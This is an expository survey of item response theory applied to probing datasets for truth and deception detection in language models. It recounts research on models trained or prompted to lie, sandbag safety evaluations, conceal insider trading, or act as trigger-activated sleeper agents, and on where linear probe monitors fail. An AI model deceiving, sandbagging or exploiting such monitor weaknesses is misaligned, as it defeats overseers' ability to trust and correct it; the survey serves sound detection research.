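# Item response theory for building and checking language-model probing datasets

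## What probes are and what item response theory measures

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a reply deceptive, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers use probes to study what a model represents, and some hope to use them to monitor for deception. They train and test each probe on a set of labelled examples called a probing dataset.

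Item response theory is a family of statistical models from educational measurement. It describes how the chance of a correct answer depends on both the person answering and the question, and it plays a large part in building and scoring exams such as the SAT. If each labelled example in a probing dataset is treated as a question, the same models might show which examples are useful and which are faulty.

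### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a study of how to extract concept probes, uses models in which this list has between 2,048 and 2,560 entries. A single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person could name, so researchers train a classifier on the whole list.

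*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard definition of a probe. An original model turns an input into a representation at some layer, and a separate classifier, the probe, maps that representation to a property. Researchers train the probe on examples whose property they already know and leave the original model unchanged. Belinkov adds that the score depends on the probe, the probing dataset, the original model and its training data, so a figure like 87.8% means little without something to compare it with.

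The usual choice is a linear probe. It multiplies each of the d activations by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The logistic function then turns the score into a probability:

P(label is positive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Training searches for weights that bring these probabilities close to the labels. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which trains probes to detect errors, uses this form after rescaling each activation by its mean and standard deviation in the training data. A cruder method needs no search. It subtracts the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples, then scores a new example by how far it lies along the resulting direction. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) uses this method to separate successful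 from failed attempts at problems.

The classifier is kept simple because a more flexible one can reach high accuracy by building a complicated rule of its own, and its success then reveals little about how the model organises the information. Belinkov reports that Hewitt and Liang tested this by training probes on randomly assigned labels, which a probe can only memorise. Nonlinear probes did well on the random labels too, while linear probes tended to do much better on the real labels than on the random ones.

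In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive from non-deceptive arguments that Llama and Qwen models had written. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and passed 90% on the reasoning versions of those models.

### Training sets, test sets and AUROC

A probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples perfectly whether or not it has found anything general. *Geometric Evolution Maps*, for example, uses 400 training examples and over 2,000 dimensions. Training accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that a probe generalizes, so researchers test it on examples held out from training. In the same study, however, logistic probes scored a perfect 1.0 on held-out examples in 67% of the comparisons. These scores suggest that the probes generalize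 well, but a test can't be used to rank probes when most of them get every example right.

The choice of labels matters as much as the number of examples. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes an experiment on a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes trained to classify the stone on a square as black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, linear probes reached 99%. The model was the same in both cases, so someone who tried only the black-and-white labels might have concluded that it had no linear representation of the board.

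Measuring accuracy requires a cut-off score, above which the probe's answer counts as "deceptive" and below which it counts as "honest". Many studies avoid choosing one by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots true positives against false positives as the cut-off moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* describes for medical tests.

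If a probe scores three deceptive replies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two honest ones at 0.5 and 0.2, there are six deceptive–honest pairs. The probe ranks five correctly and one wrongly (0.4 against 0.5), so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC also depends on which pairs are counted. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* compares a successful attempt only with failed attempts at the same problem, so a probe cannot score well merely by recognising easy problems.

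Accuracy is an equally weighted average over examples, and AUROC is an equally weighted average over positive-negative pairs. Neither shows whether a probe's errors came from hard, ambiguous or mislabeled examples.

### Why a decodable property may go unused

If the examples are good and the probe scores highly on held-out data, the property can be decoded from the activations. But there is now fairly strong evidence that a model may not rely on this decodable information when it produces its output.

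Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Amnesic Probing* that high probe accuracy doesn't show whether a model uses a property. They studied BERT, an older model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, deleted the direction it found from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they tested BERT's word prediction again. A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. A probe identified broad part-of-speech categories with 92% accuracy, and deleting those cut word-prediction accuracy to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%.

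Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a related test on a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with prompts that told the model to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of candidate features, and ranked the features by how closely they line up with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responds to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing these shared features changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The contrast was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, when they chose features on half of the statements and measured the effect on the other half, so the 27% figure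 overstates how cleanly the groups separate.

A model's answer can also depend on activations that probes decode poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping some middle-layer activations between images changes the model's answer, although probes recover little about the count from those activations.

The negative results call for some caution. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a model may hold the same information in more than one place, so unchanged behaviour after a deletion does not prove that the model did not use the deleted information. They also point out that some applications, such as monitoring, need only detection and not an explanation of the mechanism. For example, simple linear probes identified the triggered behaviour of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to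 misbehave when a hidden cue appears, with an AUROC above 99%.

Item response theory also cannot settle the causal question of whether the model uses what a probe decodes. It works from a record of right and wrong answers, and the probe's answers are the same in either case. The record can show how the examples function as a test.

### A school test, item by item

Suppose forty pupils sit a twenty-question arithmetic test. The teacher records 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one in a table with a row for each pupil and a column for each question. In testing, the pupils are called respondents, the questions items and the table the response matrix. Classical test theory, the older approach, focuses on each pupil's total, which is the sum of a row. Item response theory models every cell of the table instead. According to *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), the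 theory's main advantage over the older approach is that it estimates the properties of people and of questions separately. Pupils who answer different questions can then be placed on the same scale.

Each respondent has an ability, θ. It is a position on a scale with no natural zero or unit, so analysts usually set the average to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. A pupil at θ = 1 is one standard deviation above the average of the group. The simplest model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each item one number, its difficulty b. This is the one-parameter logistic model, or 1PL:

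P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

In the 1PL, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability (θ) and difficulty (b). The chance is 50% when the two are equal and rises as θ moves above b. The item characteristic curve shows this chance at each level of ability. In the 1PL, all items have curves of the same shape, placed further left or right according to difficulty.

Real questions differ in more than difficulty. A well-made arithmetic question separates pupils who can do long division from those who cannot. A badly worded one may catch both kinds almost equally. The two-parameter model (2PL) adds discrimination, a, to capture this:

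P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A larger a makes the curve steeper around b. The three-parameter model (3PL) adds a floor, c, for respondents who guess:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On a multiple-choice question with four options, the guessing floor c might be about 0.25. When the item response model includes guessing, the chance of a correct answer at θ = b is halfway between c and 1, rather than 50%.

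An item with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1.5 shows what the parameters do. A respondent at θ = 1 answers it correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82, and a respondent at θ = −1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(1.5)), or about 0.18. If the discrimination drops to 0.5, these probabilities become 0.62 and 0.38. The difficulty is the same, but a correct answer is now much weaker evidence about who gave it. The last column of the table keeps a at 1.5 and adds a guessing floor of one half.

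| Ability θ | a = 1.5, b = 0 | a = 0.5, b = 0 | a = 1.5, b = 0, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

The guessing column matters because many probing datasets have only two labels, so random guessing gets about half of a balanced set right. The chance of success rises by 0.64 between θ = −1 and θ = 1 without guessing, but by only 0.32 with it. Guessing therefore halves how much the item helps distinguish the two respondents, even if the item has no other flaws.

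Some analysts also put a ceiling on the curve. *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?* (2025) lets the highest chance of success fall below 1, since even the strongest respondent may fail an ambiguous item. Educational testers normally require *a* to be positive, so that more able people do better. Dropping that requirement helps find errors, because an item that strong respondents fail and weak ones pass may have the wrong answer in its key.

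When a probe is trained, the activations are known and only the weights have to be found. In item response theory, the analyst has only the table of ones and zeros, and has to estimate both the abilities and the item parameters from it. The estimates are therefore relative to the group that took the test. If the average ability is set to 0 by convention, an item with b = 0 is of middling difficulty for that group, and the same item could have a quite different b in a stronger group whose average is also set to 0.

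### One trait and local independence

The formulas above rest on two assumptions that will matter when the respondents are probes.

The models assume that a single trait, measured by one number θ, captures everything about a respondent that affects the answers. An arithmetic test full of long word problems may violate this assumption because it also measures reading. A deception dataset could also violate it if half its examples depended on factual knowledge and half on tone of voice. Some versions of the models allow several abilities per respondent, but they require estimating more parameters.

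The other assumption is local independence, which means that once θ is known, a respondent's answer to one item carries no further information about their answer to another. The chance of getting two items right is then the product of the separate chances. For two items like the first one in the table, a respondent at θ = 1 gets both right with probability 0.82 × 0.82, or about 0.67. If the second item is a near-copy of the first, the true figure is closer to 0.82, because a respondent who solves one will also solve the other. Assuming independence in that case counts the same evidence twice and makes the estimate of θ look more precise than it is.

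Analysts can check both assumptions. Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016), in *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, compared models with one and two traits. They then removed items that depended on one another, fitted the curve badly or had curves too flat to distinguish stronger respondents from weaker ones, and refitted the model until no more items needed removing.

Lalor and colleagues, who believed they were the first to apply item response theory to natural language processing, used the answers of about 1,000 people to each of two sets of 90 sentence pairs. In 2021, *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues) used the answers of 18 language models instead of people to compare 29 datasets, and *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues) analysed 161 systems on the 11,873 questions of a reading-comprehension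 leaderboard. The respondents in these studies were people or whole systems doing a task, not probes reading activations.

Item response theory can be used to check whether each example in a probing dataset is informative, redundant, or wrong or biased. An informative example separates better probes from worse ones at the levels of ability where the probes lie. Test information measures this. A redundant example adds little to what other examples already establish. An example is wrong if its label is mistaken, and biased if it favours one group of probes over another of equal ability, which testers call differential item functioning.

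## How concept and deception datasets are built and filtered now

Researchers try to keep faulty examples out of probing datasets by writing matched pairs that differ only in the concept of interest, then filtering them with a judge model, by hand, or by checking what the probed model believes. These methods deal fairly well with faults the builder has thought of. Very few of them look at how a range of probes did on each example, which is the evidence item response theory would use.

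### True and false statements

Truth is a convenient concept to start with because a reference table can supply the labels. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) and Marks and Tegmark (2024) built widely used sets of short factual statements, with each set covering one topic, such as cities, translations or the symbols of chemical elements. For example, the template "The city of ___ is in ___" gives a true statement when filled with Bishkek and Kyrgyzstan, and a false one when Germany replaces Kyrgyzstan. The two statements differ in one word, so neither length nor grammar distinguishes them.

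A probe can still classify these statements correctly without tracking truth. "Bishkek" and "Kyrgyzstan" often occur together in ordinary text, while "Bishkek" and "Germany" rarely do, so a probe that responded only to familiar pairings would get every statement right. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on Azaria and Mitchell's data misclassified negated versions of statements they were trained on, which suggests a fault of this kind, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*.

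Builders therefore add negations. "The city of Bishkek is not in Kyrgyzstan" contains the familiar pairing but is false. A probe that relied on familiarity would get the affirmative statements right and the negated ones wrong, so its accuracy would be 50% on an even mixture. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) compare eight earlier truth and deception probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They train one of these on affirmative and negated statements about cities and translations, following Marks and Tegmark, and Bürger and colleagues (2024). For a probe of their own, they add Azaria and Mitchell's statements about chemical elements, as filtered for quality by Bürger and colleagues. Filtering matters even for simple facts, because a template turns any error in the reference table into a mislabelled example.

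The text around a statement also affects how well a probe works. Von Klinski and colleagues trained one probe on bare statements and another on the same statements placed in a chat as the model's reply, with activations taken at the end of the reply. On a test with models playing characters who hold false beliefs, the probe trained on bare statements had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.90 for the one trained on chats.

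### Balancing, control tasks and simple baselines

If 80% of a dataset's statements are true, a classifier that always answers "true" is 80% accurate. Builders usually prevent this by including equal numbers of each label, but other properties can still correlate with the label. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish test prompts from real use. Some of their training examples end with the model choosing option A or B, so they split the options evenly to keep a probe from learning the letter.

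Another approach is to add examples in which the unwanted cue suggests the wrong label. A sycophantic reply agrees with a user's false claim, so a probe for sycophancy might learn to detect agreement. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses a dataset in which 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agree with a user who is right. A probe that had learned to detect only agreement would misclassify those replies as sycophantic.

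*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applies several of these controls at once. Its dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, with at most 8,000 per family. It has equal numbers of each label and controls for length and number of messages. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on whether the final "Yes" or "No" is a lie. "Yes" is honest after an honest answer and a lie after a deceptive one, and "No" is the reverse. The data includes all four combinations, so a probe has to relate the final word to the earlier answer.

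After creating the examples, researchers can test whether a probe's score depends on something trivial. *Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues) assembles 208 probing datasets covering grammar, meaning and the structure of texts, and checks its probes for memorisation using control tasks, Hewitt and Liang's random-label test.

Nguyen and colleagues compared their chosen probe with simpler baselines. The probe separated test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.598 for counting special characters, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.517 for random directions in activation space. The probe must therefore pick up more than length or special characters alone. It could still depend on a mixture of surface features, and the researchers noticed that the prompts it classed as tests often had more structure or formatting. The length baseline's 0.584 is an average over the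 whole dataset, so it could reflect a weak link between length and prompt type across all prompts, or a small group of prompts that can be classified by length alone. Only figures for individual prompts could distinguish these two cases.

These controls don't help if the label means something different from the concept. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) that evaluation-awareness datasets usually label each prompt by its source. A benchmark question is labelled "evaluation" whether or not the model recognises it as an evaluation.

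To label each prompt, they trained a model to add a marker to its reply when it believes it is being evaluated. With no system prompt, the model produced the marker on 91% of prompts from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, less than 1% of prompts from IFEval, which tests instruction-following, and 8% of conversations with real users. Labels based on source would put MMLU and IFEval in the same class. The marker is only a proxy for the model's belief, and the model was trained to produce it, but the wide gap between MMLU and IFEval suggests that many source labels are poor indicators of whether the model believed it was being evaluated.

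### Instruction pairs and the Goldowsky-Dill probe

Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes or intends as well as on what it writes. The most common solution is to use a pair of instructions. Natarajan and colleagues describe a version in which one prompt reads "pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The same unfinished reply, "The blue whale is the…", follows both prompts. The researchers write this reply themselves and feed it to the model as if the model had produced it. They then train a probe on the activations from the reply to predict which instruction came before it.

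The probe never uses the last five tokens of the full sentence, because with them it could respond to the truth of the finished statement, "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." At "is the", the sentence could still end up true or false, so any difference in the activations should reflect the instruction. In replications, Natarajan and colleagues drop five tokens and average over the rest, while Bajwa and Poesio drop five words from each of 306 true facts.

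The design removes differences in the reply's wording, but the instruction in the context still predicts the label perfectly. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting a trace of the word "deceptive". Nobody checks whether the model followed the instruction on a particular fact. If it ignored the instruction for some facts, the labels on those pairs would not mark a real difference in the model. In Natarajan and colleagues' experiments, the wording of the instruction affected the finished probe far more than the choice of facts did.

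Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this design in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two training sets, one of instruction pairs and the other of replies to simple role-playing scenarios. They used logistic regression, with rescaled activations and a penalty on large weights according to Bajwa and Poesio, who reproduce their settings. A reply's score is the average of its tokens' scores.

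The test cases were meant to be more realistic than the training data. In some, the model conceals insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probe distinguished honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. At a cut-off that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies unrelated to deception, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive replies. The researchers still judged this insufficient as a robust defence.

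In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own study, the probe gave much lower scores to ordinary chat than to text from the deception scenarios, so it may partly detect text related to deception. This makes ordinary chat an easy set of negative examples. A cut-off that flags 1% of it could flag many more honest replies in situations that tempt the model to lie.

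The other probes in the same study had different weaknesses. The one trained on role-playing separated honest from deceptive replies well but did not separate deceptive replies from ordinary chat. Another used the activations after an added exchange in which the model denies that its last response was deceptive. It separated deceptive replies from ordinary chat almost perfectly. Apollo Research also found individual failures of the main probe by reading examples. These included high scores for honest confessions of earlier deception and an unexplained high score for at least one plainly honest reply.

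Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce the published detection rates only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the cut-off from individual token scores, pooled over all the ordinary chat replies, instead of from each reply's average score. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive role-playing replies, down from 96%. The correction does not affect the AUROCs.

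### Role-play, paired replies and a single question

In an instruction pair, the reply stays the same and the context changes. Role-playing data can instead keep the context the same and change the reply. The role-playing test set from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues has 371 scenarios. In each one, the model plays a character with a reason to lie, and a user asks a question that touches on that reason. Each question has an honest and a deceptive answer, which gives 742 examples. Bajwa and Poesio call the labels in such data "content-defined" and those in instruction pairs "context-defined".

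If a dataset's honest and deceptive examples differ only in context, a probe can learn to detect the instruction. If they differ only in the reply, it can learn to detect whatever the deceptive replies have in common, such as being unlikely or oddly worded. Testing the probe on the same kind of dataset can't reveal the shortcut.

DolusChat is a much larger dataset of paired replies, with about 65,000 examples. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used several commercial language models to write the examples, each with a system prompt, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. The system prompt contains facts that bear on the question, and a reply counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the earlier conversation, so anyone can check a label from the transcript alone. This definition leaves out misleading statements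 that don't contradict the conversation, and lies about facts the conversation never mentions.

At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a probe built from one pair of examples. The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two sets of activations as the probe. It reached an AUROC of 99.3% on sleeper agents that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

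The researchers tried alternatives to check whether their result was misleading. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Directions built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to dangerous behaviour reached up to 98.7%. They found that these models represent the trigger so prominently that many directions pick it up, possibly because of how the models were trained. The test was therefore too easy to show much about the quality of the training pair. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a similar one-question probe, which worked poorly on their deception test sets.

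### Who wrote the lies

Most of the training text described so far is off-policy, meaning that the probed model did not write it. Researchers often use off-policy text because models seldom lie spontaneously and because the same examples can be used for many models. But a model reading somebody else's lie may have different activations from a model that is lying. FIBS is entirely off-policy for nearly all the models that Hollinsworth and colleagues probe. Some of its families contain text that various models generated themselves, but these families also include off-policy transcripts so that a probe cannot use the text's origin as a clue to the label.

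Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested how much off-policy training data matters for probes of eight behaviours. The source of the training replies affected some behaviours' probes more than others. A change of subject matter between training and test data usually lowered performance more, and deception probes lost the most AUROC from it. A builder who cannot collect on-policy lies should probably at least use training examples from the intended domain.

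Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench*, a collection of lies and honest replies from open-weight models, for testing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) uses its data for four models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The lies come from very different settings. In some, the prompt tells the model to lie. In another, researchers fine-tuned the model to assume that the user is a man or a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Existing detectors fail systematically on some of these kinds of lie, especially those that cannot be identified from the transcript alone.

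Natarajan and colleagues tested a standard instruction-pair probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten sets drawn from *Liars' Bench* and the work of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Its AUROC varied widely, from 0.374, which is worse than chance, to 0.984. Probes trained on examples from the same set they were tested on reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe can therefore separate the examples in nearly all these sets, though it may use cues specific to each set.

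### Filtering with a judge model and by hand

After generating examples, builders commonly ask another language model to check the labels. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this extensively for FIBS and estimate that 0.74% of the remaining labels are wrong (95% interval 0.57–0.99%). This low rate is plausible because their definition requires evidence in the transcript that the final statement is false. But they used the verdicts of a language model, Claude Fable 5, as the standard of correctness, so the estimate cannot include mistakes that Claude Fable 5 shares with the labels.

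Labels based on changes in a model's behaviour are much less stable. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples in 12 settings. They asked each question neutrally and then under pressure, and treated a contradictory answer as a possible lie. About 25% of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information about each case. In one setting, where the model judges text presented as its own, 46% changed.

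Many of the errors arose because the original rule counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy, when a hint from the user sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction. The researchers say the judge's labels agreed better with their own reading of a random sample, but they find it hard to trust even their best labels. On-policy text did not guarantee a general detector either, since models fine-tuned on these lies did much worse on kinds of lie missing from their training data.

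Cooney and colleagues found similar problems in part of *Liars' Bench*. In its "harm pressure" setting, a model answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, first in harmless phrasings and then in a harmful one. If it chooses the keyed answer in the harmless phrasings but a different one in the harmful phrasing, the dataset labels the different answer a lie. This label is reliable only if the answer key is correct. Cooney and colleagues used a model to review the questions, and it judged the keyed answer wrong in 20% of them, found several acceptable answers in another 8% and found no correct answer in 2%. Manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate.

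They then had a model review the labels for all the Llama 3.3 70B transcripts in this setting. It disagreed with 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels. This gap matters because errors concentrated in one class can bias a comparison between probes, while evenly scattered errors would mostly lower all the scores. The reviewing model can also be wrong, and Cooney and colleagues say they don't know how much the errors affect published results.

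Human review is slower and less common. Von Klinski and colleagues generated questions that a model would answer truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely when playing a character such as a flat-earther. They used a judge model to keep only the questions on which all three of their language models behaved as intended. The first author then checked the answer key, the assistant's answer and the character's answer for every question. The final set has 1,486 questions and 8,916 replies, two per question from each model. Because only one person did this check, there is no measure of how often two reviewers would disagree, though most of the questions are about well-established facts. Another drawback is that requiring all three models to behave as intended removes the questions on which the models differ.

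### Checking what the model believes

A model that gives a false answer may be lying, or it may not know the correct answer. These cases look the same in a transcript, so researchers first ask each question without giving the model an incentive to lie, and keep the question only if the model answers correctly.

Cooney and colleagues built a test set called Varied Deception from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. They had Claude 4.6 Opus remove questions whose answers were incorrect or not unique. They paired each remaining question with a prompt that encourages honesty and one that induces lying, drawn at random from 64 of each, and kept the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The test set has about 5,000 examples. They tuned their detectors on separate questions and prompts, so that familiarity with particular wording could not raise the detectors'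 test scores.

Von Klinski and colleagues check more strictly by sampling five answers to each question. This matters most for questions with few possible answers. A model that guessed at random on a yes/no question would pass a single check half the time and five independent checks about 3% of the time. An open-ended trivia question is much harder to guess, so one correct answer is better evidence that the model knows it. Repeated sampling gives less protection against a model that leans towards "yes" without knowing the answer, because its samples will match.

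Neither version establishes what the model believes while it is lying. A prompt that asks it to play a character might change what it treats as true, and then the false answer would be sincere. Cooney and colleagues accept this limitation and recommend Varied Deception mainly for comparing detectors.

For stronger evidence, they fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's gender or deliberate underperformance in mathematics. They kept only the replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also tested some of these models on tasks that the belief would affect indirectly, such as translating a sentence into French, where a verb's form can depend on the speaker's gender. Models fine-tuned from one base model used the assumed gender in 60% of such cases, and those from another did so in 78%. They also surveyed seven earlier families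 of models trained to deceive, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

They ran four detectors on both Varied Deception and the models trained to hide something. The first was a probe trained on instruction pairs. The second, Did-You-Lie, read the model's activations as it answered a follow-up question about whether it had lied. The third used the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth was a judge model that read the written reasoning. Across 31 models, all four detectors did better on Varied Deception when the model was more capable. On the models trained to hide something, the three detectors that did not read the reasoning did much worse.

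| Detector | Median balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Median balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest replies, so 0.5 is chance. The instruction-pair probe falls almost to chance on this measure, but its AUROC is still 0.75, which means it ranks many lies above honest replies. Much of its failure comes from a cut-off that was set on ordinary chat and doesn't suit the new examples. The judge reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

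That selection reflects a general problem, which Cooney and colleagues describe as circular. A researcher can confirm that a model holds a hidden belief only with some way to detect it, so lies that no available method can detect never enter the dataset. In item response theory terms, the belief check improves the labels but probably also removes some of the most difficult items.

### How little these studies measure per example

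None of these studies appears to fit an item response model or to report the difficulty or discrimination of individual examples, though a few come close. Natarajan and colleagues split each test set in half at random and chose the best of 16 probes on one half. That probe also ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, against 6% by chance. The correlation between the full rankings on the two halves averaged 0.69, but ranged from 0.20 to 0.99 across test sets. Educational testers use split halves in much the same way to judge whether a whole test is reliable. A correlation of 0.20 means that the choice of examples largely decides which probe looks best, but it doesn't show which examples are responsible.

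The same study also correlated the probes' scores across all the test examples to find groups of probes that behave alike. This requires a score for every probe on every example, which is close to a response matrix. The researchers used these scores to compare probes but not examples.

Waldis and colleagues come nearest to measuring redundancy. They shortened their benchmark by leaving out examples that had no significant effect on the overall ranking of language models. The shorter version reproduces the full ranking with high precision, using about 3% of the computation. Most of the original examples therefore added little to that ranking, although some might still matter for other uses, such as finding a probe's weaknesses. The deception datasets have no comparable step. A cap on the size of each family, as in FIBS, limits repetition only crudely, and matched pairs and templates produce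 near-copies by design.

| Curation step | Fault it is meant to remove | What is measured per example | What goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding negated statements | The probe detects familiar word pairings | Nothing beyond the label | Which statements still allow a shortcut |
| Balancing labels, answer letters and length | A surface property predicts the label | The property itself | Properties that nobody thought to balance |
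| Control tasks and simple baselines | Memorisation, or reliance on one obvious cue | Nothing; each gives a score for the whole dataset | Which examples the cue gives away |
| Instruction pairs without the last five tokens | The reply's wording reveals the label | Nothing; the instruction sets the label | Whether the model took up the instruction on that fact |
| Paired replies to one context | The context reveals the label | In DolusChat, whether the reply contradicts the context | Whether deceptive replies are also less likely or differently worded |
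| Review by a judge model | Wrong or ambiguous labels | The judge's verdict | Errors that the judge shares with the labels |
| Review by hand | Wrong or ambiguous labels | Usually one reader's verdict | How often readers would disagree |
| Neutral question before the lie | Honest mistakes labelled as lies | Whether the model answers correctly, once or several times | Whether the belief survives the prompt that induces the lie |
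| Cap on each family's size | One kind of example dominates | Nothing | Near-copies within a family |

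## Who takes the test: building a response matrix for a probing dataset

An item response model starts from a table of who got which item right, so the analyst has to decide who answers. For a probing dataset, language models can answer the questions behind the examples, probes can classify the examples from a model's activations, or people can read and label the examples. The formulas are the same in each case, but ability and difficulty mean different things.

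### What ability means for each respondent

Suppose a deception dataset contains a trivia question. If fifty language models answer it under a neutral prompt and the analyst scores the answers for correctness, the ability being measured is knowledge. If the prompt instead gives the models a reason to lie and the analyst scores the answers for truthfulness, the ability is closer to honesty.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. One underlying trait explained 47% of the variance in these abilities, and three explained 77%. Truthfulness had a correlation of only 0.01 with strictness in refusing requests, so a single "safety ability" would average two quite different things.

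*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) notes that ability on safety benchmarks summarises safe behaviour rather than correctness. One of its six benchmarks has questions about biology relevant to weapons and counts correct answers as unsafe, so a model that knew no biology would look very able on it.

Language models are a poor choice of respondent for judging a probe's examples. Builders of deception datasets often keep only the questions that the probed model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that model's row in the table would be all ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which all their models scored the same, since those items don't distinguish between models. That rule would also drop a question that every model can answer, even though it may be an excellent source of lies for a probe to detect.

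When probes are the respondents, ability is how well a probe predicts the dataset's labels compared with the other probes. Calling this "skill at reading the concept" assumes that the labels capture the concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that when probes are trained on honest and deceptive instructions, the labels record whether the instruction was deceptive. In a game where models could lie, such probes did not rank actual lying consistently. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) found that a probe's accuracy is an unreliable measure of how well it captures the intended concept. An item response model fitted to the same right and wrong answers has the same problem.

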